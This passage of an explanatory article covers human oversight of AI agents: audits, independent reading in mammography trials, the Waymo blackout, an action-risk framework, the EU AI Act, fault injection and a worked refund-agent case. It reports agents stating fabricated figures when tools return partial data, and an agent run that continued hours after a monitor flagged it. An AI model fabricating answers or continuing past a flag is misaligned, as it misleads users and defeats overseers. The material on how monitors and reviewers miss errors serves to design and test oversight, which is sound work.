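A person who handles only flagged cases sees a higher share of errors (a quarter instead of a tenth in the earlier confidence-threshold example), which makes the errors easier to notice. But the system doesn't flag confident systematic errors, so this person doesn't see them.

A random sample covers those cases. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and gets ten of them wrong for the same reason. An auditor checks 50 actions a day and recognises 80% of the errors among them. The chance of finding at least one error on a given day is

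1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.8)⁵⁰ ≈ 33%

so the auditor takes about three days on average, and about 30 wrong actions happen in the meantime. Once the auditor knows the cause, a search of the records can find the rest. If the same fault affected only one action in 10,000, finding it would take about 250 days. Sampling is therefore a poor defence against a rare error that does serious harm the first time.

Ghanem proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that auditing a sample catches more errors than approving every action when volume is high. Whether it does depends on how many errors a quick look reveals. In the example, a reviewer with 100 minutes could audit 50 of 1,000 actions for two minutes each, or look at all 1,000 for six seconds each. The audits catch 80% of the errors in 5% of the actions, which is 4% of all errors. Approving every action catches more if the six-second looks reveal more than 4%.

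The testers in Anthropic's experiment still refused about 5% of the dangerous commands late in a session. Even a tired approver might therefore catch slightly more of the errors visible at a glance than the audit does, and would stop the action in time. The audit catches more of the errors that take two minutes to find, such as a refund that matches the order but breaks the returns policy, because a quick look would reveal almost none of them.

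An audit is easy to cut because nothing stops working when it shrinks. If an auditor has found no errors for months, the agent may be doing well or the auditor may have stopped looking, and planting a few errors in the sample can show which. Sampling large payments more heavily than small ones focuses the auditor's time where a missed error costs the most, but the auditor then has to correct for the uneven sampling when estimating the overall error rate.

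### Reading independently of the model

In an independent reading, a person judges the case without seeing the model's answer, a program compares the two answers, and someone settles any disagreements. This can catch confident errors and omissions, because the person works out an answer instead of looking for faults in the model's. It also takes as much human time as doing the job without the model.

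Researchers have tested such combinations most thoroughly in breast screening. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 to either this standard reading or AI-supported reading. The AI, which was specialised image software and not a large model, gave each scan in the second group a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious spots for the radiologists. Scans with a score of 10 went to two radiologists and all others to one, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

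An interval cancer is one that a doctor diagnoses after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Interval cancers are the best available sign of what the screening missed.

| | With AI support | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
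| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which also reports 44.2% fewer readings by radiologists. Each scan therefore had about 1.1 readings on average instead of 2, so roughly one scan in nine had a second reader. It took a large trial to establish the gain in detection. In the interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which Sánchez reviews, the detection rates were 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

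The result for interval cancers is weaker than AusDoc's headline suggests. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 with AI support and 93 without. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI support was at most 20% worse, and the result met that standard.

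The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but reduced interval cancers by only about 0.2, so most of the additional cancers would not have come to light within two years. Finding some of them early will probably spare women harsher treatment later, while others might never have caused harm. Both kinds raise sensitivity, which is the number of cancers found divided by that number plus the interval cancers.

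MASAI did not test independent reading, because the radiologists could see the software's marks. In another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists read the scans without seeing those marks. Any scan above a set risk score went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had selected it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that three readings did better than the usual two. One radiologist plus the AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists did, or slightly more (ratio 1.04, 95% interval 1.00 to 1.09). This saved human time by removing one of the two people who already read each scan.

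Few workplaces could reproduce these results. Radiologists answer the same question thousands of times in the same form. The ASCO Post notes that the developers had trained, validated and tested the MASAI software on more than 200,000 mammograms. Most importantly, a cancer that both readers miss is often discovered within two years, and the records link it to the earlier scan. When a lawyer and a model both overlook a clause in a contract, the mistake may surface ten years later or never. An employer without such follow-up can pay for independent readings of a sample and measure the disagreements, but this won't reveal errors that the person and the model share.

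### Taking over in an emergency

To take over, a person has to notice the alarm, understand what the system was doing, work out what has gone wrong, choose a response and carry it out. Suppose this takes ten seconds for someone who was reading in the driver's seat. At 30 metres per second, the car covers 300 metres in that time. The driver can manage if the car gives a warning half a kilometre before a closed lane, but even a skilled driver can't respond in time if the warning comes 50 metres before it.

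Office systems can be just as fast. An agent that wrongly deletes 200 records a second will delete 24,000 in the two minutes a supervisor spends understanding the alarm.

Approval doesn't work when a decision can't wait for a competent review. The remaining options are to use the preset limits of Ghanem's action envelope or not to automate the action. Takeover suits a gradual decline, such as an agent that makes less progress every hour. After a sudden failure, an automatic fallback has to bring the system to a safe state before a person decides how to resume.

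Keeping one person on standby for each system would cost about as much as having people do the work, so operators share a few people among many systems. As of February 2026, about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The assistants answer questions that the cars send but don't watch the cars continuously, and Waymo says the driving software can reject their advice. Senator Markey's office writes that a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on that safeguard.

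### When every copy asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, a precaution the company introduced early in its deployment. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the requests spiked and created a backlog. Cars waiting for an answer stood still and added to the congestion.

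According to Waymo's 2026 filing to California's utilities regulator, the first traffic lights failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. Requests began to rise well above the usual number at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Not all of these stops involved failed traffic lights, and the car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops.

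SFCTA, the city's transport authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times and that the cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. The Voice of San Francisco reports that emergency staff called Waymo's hotline 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. The same event overloaded both the assistants and the hotline, which were meant to deal with stranded cars.

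Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". A hypothetical fleet shows how staffing that looks generous can fail in this way. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once every two hours on average, and each request takes an assistant one minute to answer. That makes 400 requests an hour, enough to keep 6.7 assistants busy. Ten assistants can answer 600. If the cars ask independently, the hourly number typically varies by only about 20 (√400), so it will practically never reach 600. By the standard queueing formula, a car waits about three seconds on average.

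Then the lights go out, and each car needs help after about ten minutes of driving. The ten assistants can release only ten cars a minute. Cars keep stopping faster than that until only 100 are still moving, because 100 cars that each ask every ten minutes send ten requests a minute. The other 700 stand at junctions. Each car now goes through a cycle that lasts

800 cars ÷ 10 cars a minute = 80 minutes

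of which it spends ten driving, one getting its answer and 69 waiting. More than half the fleet would be standing still within the first ten minutes. Answering every car promptly would take at least 73 assistants.

The average was a poor guide because all the cars run the same software and met the same condition. Eight hundred taxi drivers facing the same dark traffic lights would not have phoned one office to ask whether to go. Stanford CIS points out that some stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so someone had to free particular cars first, which is difficult when the system treats each car separately.

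Reducing requests helps more than hiring. If the cars in the invented example sent a tenth as many requests during the power cut, they would keep about eight assistants busy, and a team of ten could handle the load. Waymo has since made it possible to mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests. It has also added an alert for a sudden rise in requests about dead traffic lights. Fewer confirmations also mean less human checking, so reducing requests is safe only if the assistants had rarely told a car to wait. Waymo could check its records to see how often they did.

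The same thing can happen in an office. If a supplier changes its invoice format and a monitor flags every invoice in the new format, a team that normally handles 20 flags a day may get 2,000 on Monday morning. It is safer to limit the number of runs under way to what the staff could handle if every run needed help, or to make sure a run waiting for help does no harm.

### Which actions need a person

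One system can use several of these arrangements, because its actions carry different risks. Ghanem sorts actions by five criteria:

- Consequence is how much harm a wrong action does.
- Reversibility is whether someone can undo it, and how quickly. Ghanem considers this the most important criterion.
- Urgency is whether there is time for a competent person to review the action.
- Verifiability is whether a check exists that is independent of the model.
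- Adversarial exposure is whether an attacker could shape the inputs, or whether the action changes the model or its safeguards.

The criteria set the most freedom the system may have. Ghanem's examples come from software security.

| Most freedom allowed | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The system acts, and people at most hear about it afterwards | Little harm, fast automatic undo, an independent check and low exposure to attackers | Removing duplicate security alerts |
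| The system acts within preset limits, and a person can stop it and audits a sample | Too urgent for review, but reversible or independently checked; or only one of the conditions above fails | Blocking a network address for a limited time |
| The system acts only after approval | Serious harm or no easy undo, with time for an informed review | Merging code that controls logins |
| The system advises, and a person decides | No good independent check, and either serious harm or exposure to attackers | Interpreting odd behaviour in an industrial control system |

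When an agent pays suppliers, approval suits the payments because they are hard to recover but can wait a day, and a program can compare them with purchase orders. If the agent receives a request to change a supplier's bank details, it should only pass the request on, because a fraudster may have written it and nothing in the company's records can confirm the new account number. An employee should then phone the supplier on a number already on file.

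Some rows overlap. An irreversible action that passes every other test qualifies both for preset limits, because it fails only one condition, and for approval. Elsewhere in the article, Ghanem reserves preset limits for reversible actions, so approval, the stricter row, is the sensible choice. The framework is untested, and it leaves each organisation to set its own thresholds for "serious" and "fast". Ghanem also notes that physical systems, where actions often can't be undone, need separate treatment.

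People keep three functions even when every action in a system runs without approval. The first is setting the specification that the automatic checks rely on, because only the people the system serves are entitled to decide what it should do. Ghanem also reserves related decisions for people, such as whether to widen the preset limits, switch off a safeguard or replace the model.

The second function is accountability. According to Ghanem, current law makes a named person or organisation answer for a system's risks, though a country could change that law. People who expect to answer for a decision tend to take more care over it.

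The third is the power to halt the system. An attacker who has corrupted a model may have corrupted every check that relies on it, so the halt has to work from outside the system. A simple watchdog program can trigger it, but a person has to choose the threshold and answer for that choice. The halt also has to be quick enough to be useful, and only a drill can test that. During the San Francisco power cut, the service was suspended 55 minutes after requests rose.

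Ghanem assigns these functions mainly to an accountable owner, who should be independent of the team that builds or runs the model. An operator approves individual actions, and a supervisor watches the system within its limits. If one person does all three jobs, daily approvals can easily keep them from asking whether the limits are still right.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. In Ghanem's summary, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and intervene or stop them. The systems must also enable those people to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly.

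The duty does not apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws. The date for stand-alone systems was previously 2 August 2026. National Law Review's examples of the listed areas are employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and its example of the products is medical devices.

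The rules apply to a high-risk system already on the market before the date that applies to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An operator who replaces the model inside an older system will have to judge whether that counts as a significant change.

Critics argue that a human overseer can give false assurance. Dickerson, writing about military AI, calls a person whose only function is to approve a machine's actions "not a safeguard but a design failure", and considers the illusion of oversight worse than having none. That depends on whether the overseer replaces other safeguards. An approver who catches 14% of dangerous commands helps if the other safeguards stay. But if a company drops a classifier that catches 89% because a person now approves every command, the share of dangerous commands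 that get through rises from 11% to 86%.

The criticism applies more to the easiest ways of showing compliance with Article 14 than to its wording, which requires effective oversight. A stop button, a training certificate and a log full of approvals don't show how many errors the overseers catch. Ghanem suggests comparing how often they overrule the system with how often it is wrong. If an audit finds errors in 3% of cases and the approver overrules the system in 0.2%, the approver is catching at most one error in 15.

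## Testing the whole arrangement, with one case worked through

A company can test its agent, second model, rules and reviewers separately and still not know how many errors get past all of them. The errors that reach a later check are the ones earlier checks missed, and those may be harder to catch than the errors used to test that check separately.

### A reliability programme

Pan and colleagues adapt methods engineers use on whole systems to AI. Their programme begins with a written reliability case, which they want operators to complete before giving a system more autonomy. For an agent that decides refund claims, the case might define the task as applying the current returns policy to online orders of up to $500, and a failure as a wrong amount, a wrong refusal or an unauthorised payment. It also sets out the measures, tests and monitoring, as well as the changes that would make the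 evidence out of date.

The next step is failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system can fail, with the causes, signs and controls for each. Part of the list for a refund agent could look like this.

| Failure | Likely cause | Sign | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount on every sale item | The agent misreads the policy | None on single claims; an audit of a random sample finds it | A rule that compares the refund with the payment; clearer policy text |
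| Wrong amount on some runs | Chance in drawing the output | Runs disagree | A vote |
| Refund for half an order | The order database returns only some of the items | The number of items doesn't match the invoice | A program that compares the two before payment |
| Customer paid twice | The confirmation gets lost and the agent tries again | Two payments for one claim | A payment system that recognises a repeated request |
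| Hundreds of claims waiting | A new invoice format sets off the monitor | The queue grows | A limit on claims in progress; staff who can take over |

Each row needs a test that deliberately causes the failure and checks that the sign appears and the control works. Pan and colleagues advise testing ordinary conditions first, then concentrating on conditions where failures are most likely or most severe, because random tests may rarely cover them.

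After launch, operators monitor the system and record every incident, its cause and the correction. They also need to record how much the system was used. Pan and colleagues show why with reports from companies that tested self-driving cars in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's cars left autonomous mode 224 times and Zoox's 58 times, but Waymo's rate per mile was about a seventh of Zoox's.

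Exposure also makes it possible to check whether corrections work. The rate for another company, Cruise, fell by about 7% a month, clearly more than chance would explain. Waymo's appeared to fall by 2% a month, but chance could explain that. In such cases, Pan and colleagues recommend further monitoring instead of reporting progress.

Most classical methods carry over to AI agents if we redefine some terms. Engineers stress a machine part with heat or vibration, and they can stress an agent with reworded requests, missing data or hostile documents. A repair can be retraining, a clearer policy text or a stricter rule, and exposure can be measured in tool calls instead of running hours.

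Test results for an agent also go out of date sooner. A pump's results apply to other pumps of the same design until they wear out, but an agent's apply only to one combination of model, prompt, documents, tools and permissions. Changing any of these can change which errors the agent makes and which of them the checks miss. Pan and colleagues therefore want operators to document every change and retest whatever it affects. A new model version means repeating nearly all the tests, including the test of whether maker and checker fail together. A new returns policy affects the agent, the rules and the answer key.

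The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) from the EDPS, the data protection authority for EU institutions, advises re-evaluating human oversight whenever the system changes, because the operators' training may have become obsolete.

Nobody has yet measured how much such a programme reduces failures of agents in real use. Pan and colleagues note that most studies of agents use simulated tasks or faults the researchers constructed, and that no public collection of field records links agents' failures to their exposure.

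### Injecting faults

*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out that some faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for. Engineers therefore cause them deliberately. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces one form of this practice, chaos engineering, to Netflix, whose engineers caused failures in live systems to see whether the service would keep working. For a refund agent, it is safer to run these tests on a copy of the system with test accounts.

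The most revealing faults are those that look like success. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) injected nine kinds of fault into the tools of four agents over 2,100 runs. Depending on the model, agents stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 6% to 26% of runs. When a tool returned only part of the data, the rate was 38%. In one run, the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because it had received only half the rows. When the system refused access to a file, the agents usually said they had no answer.

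Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor that combined a stronger model with checks in ordinary code, such as whether the figures in the answer appeared in any tool's output. False answers fell from 17.3% of runs to 10.8%, and correct ones rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. An early version, which asked the model whether an answer was fabricated, had rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones. The code checks can also miss errors caused by missing data. If half the rows never reached the agent, a program that adds up the rows it did receive will get the same wrong total. To catch the error, the program needs an outside figure, such as the number of rows in the database.

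A fault test also needs fault-free runs for comparison. In Kraishan (2026), *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, six models treated a tool's result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when it was an explicit error and in 58.8% when it was a plausible wrong value. They did the same in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so many of the wrong values they seemed to catch may have been false alarms. Telling the models to check each result made no difference.

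Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A tester who didn't know this would blame the injected faults for much of the ordinary variation between runs. Kraishan also found that some faults never took effect, because the agent didn't call the affected tool. The tester has to leave those runs out, or they will count as recoveries.

When an agent relies on false information, diagnosing the failure depends partly on whether it had already seen evidence to the contrary. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) planted false information in the results of customer-service tools. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the false information and at some point also saw evidence against it. In 27 of those runs, the evidence arrived only after the agent had first used the information, so the agent needed to look things up earlier. In the other 17, the agent had the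 evidence in time and still went wrong.

Refund systems also need a test for interrupted payments. If the connection fails just after a payment goes through, the agent lacks the information to decide whether to try again. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, simulated crashes followed by a repeat of the same request. With simple safeguards, the action happened twice in 117 of 200 cases. With the full set, which gave each action a fixed identity so that the receiving system could recognise a repeat, the action never happened twice.

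When Xu switched off the step that checks the receiving system's records after a crash, there were still no duplicates, but the outcome remained unclear in all 100 cases where the crash came just after the action. For a refund, staff would then have to find out whether the customer had been paid. The full safeguards cut the number of actions the system could process per second to about a seventh of the simplest version's, so they suit payments better than routine lookups.

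### Planting errors

Besides injecting faults to see how the agent copes with broken tools, testers can plant errors in its work to see whether the safeguards catch them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes planting flaws in the work of AI companies' internal agents and counting how many get past both the automatic monitors and the human reviewers. The US Transportation Security Administration similarly projects images of weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray pictures. Pistillo and colleagues found published tests of the companies' monitors, but no published tests of the human reviewers who come after them.

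The result depends heavily on which errors the tester plants. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI reviewers on errors planted in psychology papers. The first errors were too obvious to make a useful test, so the final set had 100 subtler ones, many of them made by deleting text. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions. Litvak did not measure false alarms.

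People also catch large errors more often than small ones. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 29% of planted errors when the AI's rating was two points off and 55% when it was four points off. A tester can therefore get almost any catch rate by choosing the size of the errors, which is another reason to use the agent's own past mistakes.

Planted errors probably make the safeguards look somewhat better than they are, because people and models behave differently when they suspect a test. Planting the errors at irregular times in ordinary work reduces this problem, but the system then needs to remove any that get through before they affect a customer.

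### Drills for taking over

A drill tests whether people can stop the system and carry on without it. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A drill that measured only how quickly someone responded to the alarm would have missed most of the delay. Drills should therefore time three intervals: from the failure to the alarm, from the alarm to the start of the review, and from the start of the review until the system is safe.

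The staff on duty need the authority to stop the system, and EDPS recommends that they be able to do so without fear of reprisal. It also recommends that their employer periodically test the decisions they make without the system's help. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, suggests having the option to switch to manual work if the service fails.

A drill may show that the company has too few staff to do the work by hand. If an agent decides 10,000 claims a day and a person needs four minutes for each, staff would need about 667 hours to do one day's work. The company therefore has to decide in advance which claims staff will handle first and how long the others can wait. It should also practise for a sudden rise in flagged cases, like the surge of requests during the San Francisco power cut.

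### What a clean record shows

Suppose a test finds no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes the chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) uses this rule to plan a few hundred runs per test condition before claiming that agents cause damage less than 1% of the time.

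Small tests provide very little evidence about rare failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 prompts that finds no harmful output. This result lowers the odds that harmful output occurs once in 1,000 prompts, rather than half as often, by only 23%. The same result is strong evidence against a rate of once in 100 prompts.

A refund agent that decides 10,000 claims a day produces 30,000 trials in three days, but someone has to work out the right decision for each. At four minutes per claim, that takes 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person.

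For systematic errors, n is the number of different claims tested. Running 100 claims 300 times each gives 30,000 runs, but n is still 100, so a clean result shows only that fewer than about 3% of claims are affected. If the agent makes a systematic error on 1% of claims, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of the 100 is affected, and running them again will never reveal the error.

The formula for the effective number of votes on a panel also gives a rough estimate of how many independent runs the repeated runs of one task equal. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* measured correlations between 0.59 and 0.95 for repeated runs of programming tasks. Even at 0.59, 300 runs of one claim count as only 1.7 independent runs, and the 30,000 runs count as about 170. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) similarly found that ten ratings of the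 same item by one model count as only one to two independent ratings.

Different claims can also be too similar. A thousand claims from a single sale mostly test how the agent reads one clause of the policy. A random sample from several weeks of real claims is a better basis for the 3/n rule.

### A refund agent with four safeguards

The figures in this case are invented. An agent decides 10,000 refund claims a day and gets 200 wrong. It misreads the policy on 120 claims and would get them wrong on every run. Another 800 claims each have a 10% chance of a random error, which adds 80 errors a day.

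The company runs the agent three times on each claim and follows the majority. This cuts the error rate on the 800 claims from 10% to 2.8%, or about 22 errors. Adding the 120 systematic errors brings the total to about 142.

A second model then checks every decision. It misses 60% of the agent's errors, so it flags 57 and passes 85. Fixed rules, such as a limit at the price the customer paid, stop 40 of the 85. The other 45 take effect without human review.

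The second model also flags 3% of the correct decisions, or 296 claims. Reviewers therefore see about 350 claims a day, and only one in six is wrong. At four minutes each, this takes about 24 hours of work, or three full-time reviewers. They catch 80% of the errors among the flagged claims and miss 11. About 57 wrong decisions a day still get through, so the safeguards remove 72% of the errors.

Suppose the company had planned the system knowing only that the agent was 98% accurate. It would have assumed that errors were random, so each claim had a 2% chance of an error. It would also have assumed that the second model missed 20% of the agent's errors, because it missed 20% of planted errors from another source. The coincident-failure ratio is actually 3. The rules and the reviewers catch the same shares of errors as before.

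| Errors per day | What happens | What the plan predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | 200 | 200 |
| Left after the vote | 142.4 | 11.8 |
| Flagged by the second model | 57.0 | 9.5 |
| Passed by the second model | 85.4 | 2.4 |
| Stopped by the rules | 40.0 | 1.1 |
| Past both the second model and the rules | 45.4 | 1.3 |
| Missed by reviewers | 11.4 | 1.9 |
| Wrong decisions that take effect | 56.8 | 3.2 |

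The plan predicts about 3 wrong decisions a day, and the real number is 18 times as high. Most of the gap comes from assuming that errors are random. Correcting only the mix of systematic and random errors would raise the prediction to 38, while correcting only the second model's miss rate would raise it to 5.

Once the system is running, reviewers will find about 46 errors a day instead of the 8 the plan implies. This means that far more errors are reaching reviewers than expected, but a manager could easily take it as a sign that the safeguards are working well.

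Tests could expose the mistake before launch. If the company ran a few hundred claims several times each, it would find that most errors are systematic. To test the later checks together, it could take 100 wrong decisions that survived the vote in trials and mix them into a day's claims. About 40 would get past the second model, the rules and the reviewers (95% interval roughly 31 to 50), compared with the 27 predicted in the plan. If the company used errors from an unrelated source instead, about 27 would get through, and the test would seem to confirm the plan.

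### Which change would help most

The next table changes one thing at a time and keeps the other catch rates the same.

| Change | Wrong decisions left per day |
|---|---|
| None | 57 |
| Vote among five runs instead of three | 51 |
| Reviewers catch every flagged error | 45 |
| A second model that misses 30% instead of 60% | 43 |
| Rules that stop 60 of the 85 errors instead of 40 | 37 |
| Clearer policy text that prevents half the systematic errors | 33 |

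Even perfect reviewers would miss 45 errors, because the claims containing them never reach review. Running every claim two more times would add 20,000 runs a day and prevent six errors. The most effective change is to correct the cause of the most common systematic errors. If the agent misreads one clause about sale items, rewriting that clause could prevent 60 errors a day at almost no running cost. If rewriting doesn't work, a rule for that clause is the next best choice.

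The company first has to find the cause. The reviewers' records are the obvious place to start, since 46 confirmed errors a day should reveal any common misreading that the second model catches. A misreading that both models share will rarely appear there, so someone also has to audit claims that nothing flagged or stopped. About 9,600 claims a day fall into this group, including 45 with errors. An auditor who checks 100 a day and recognises 80% of the errors will find one about every two or three days. The checking takes nearly seven hours a day, about as much time as reviewers would save if the second model's false alarm rate fell from 3% to 2%.

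*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) also suggests that it is worth checking cases the AI doesn't flag. It simulates using AI to find payment errors in SNAP, the US food assistance programme. Even if the AI found every error of the kinds it can detect, reviewing only the cases it flags would bring just 21 jurisdictions to the study's target. Combining this with ordinary review would raise that to 27, partly because ordinary review also finds errors in unflagged cases.

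The company should then test the new policy text by running the agent several times on past sale-item claims that it got wrong, and on similar claims that it got right, in case the new wording causes a different misreading. It should also give the second model the new text and measure that model's miss rate again, because the remaining errors may be ones it catches less often.
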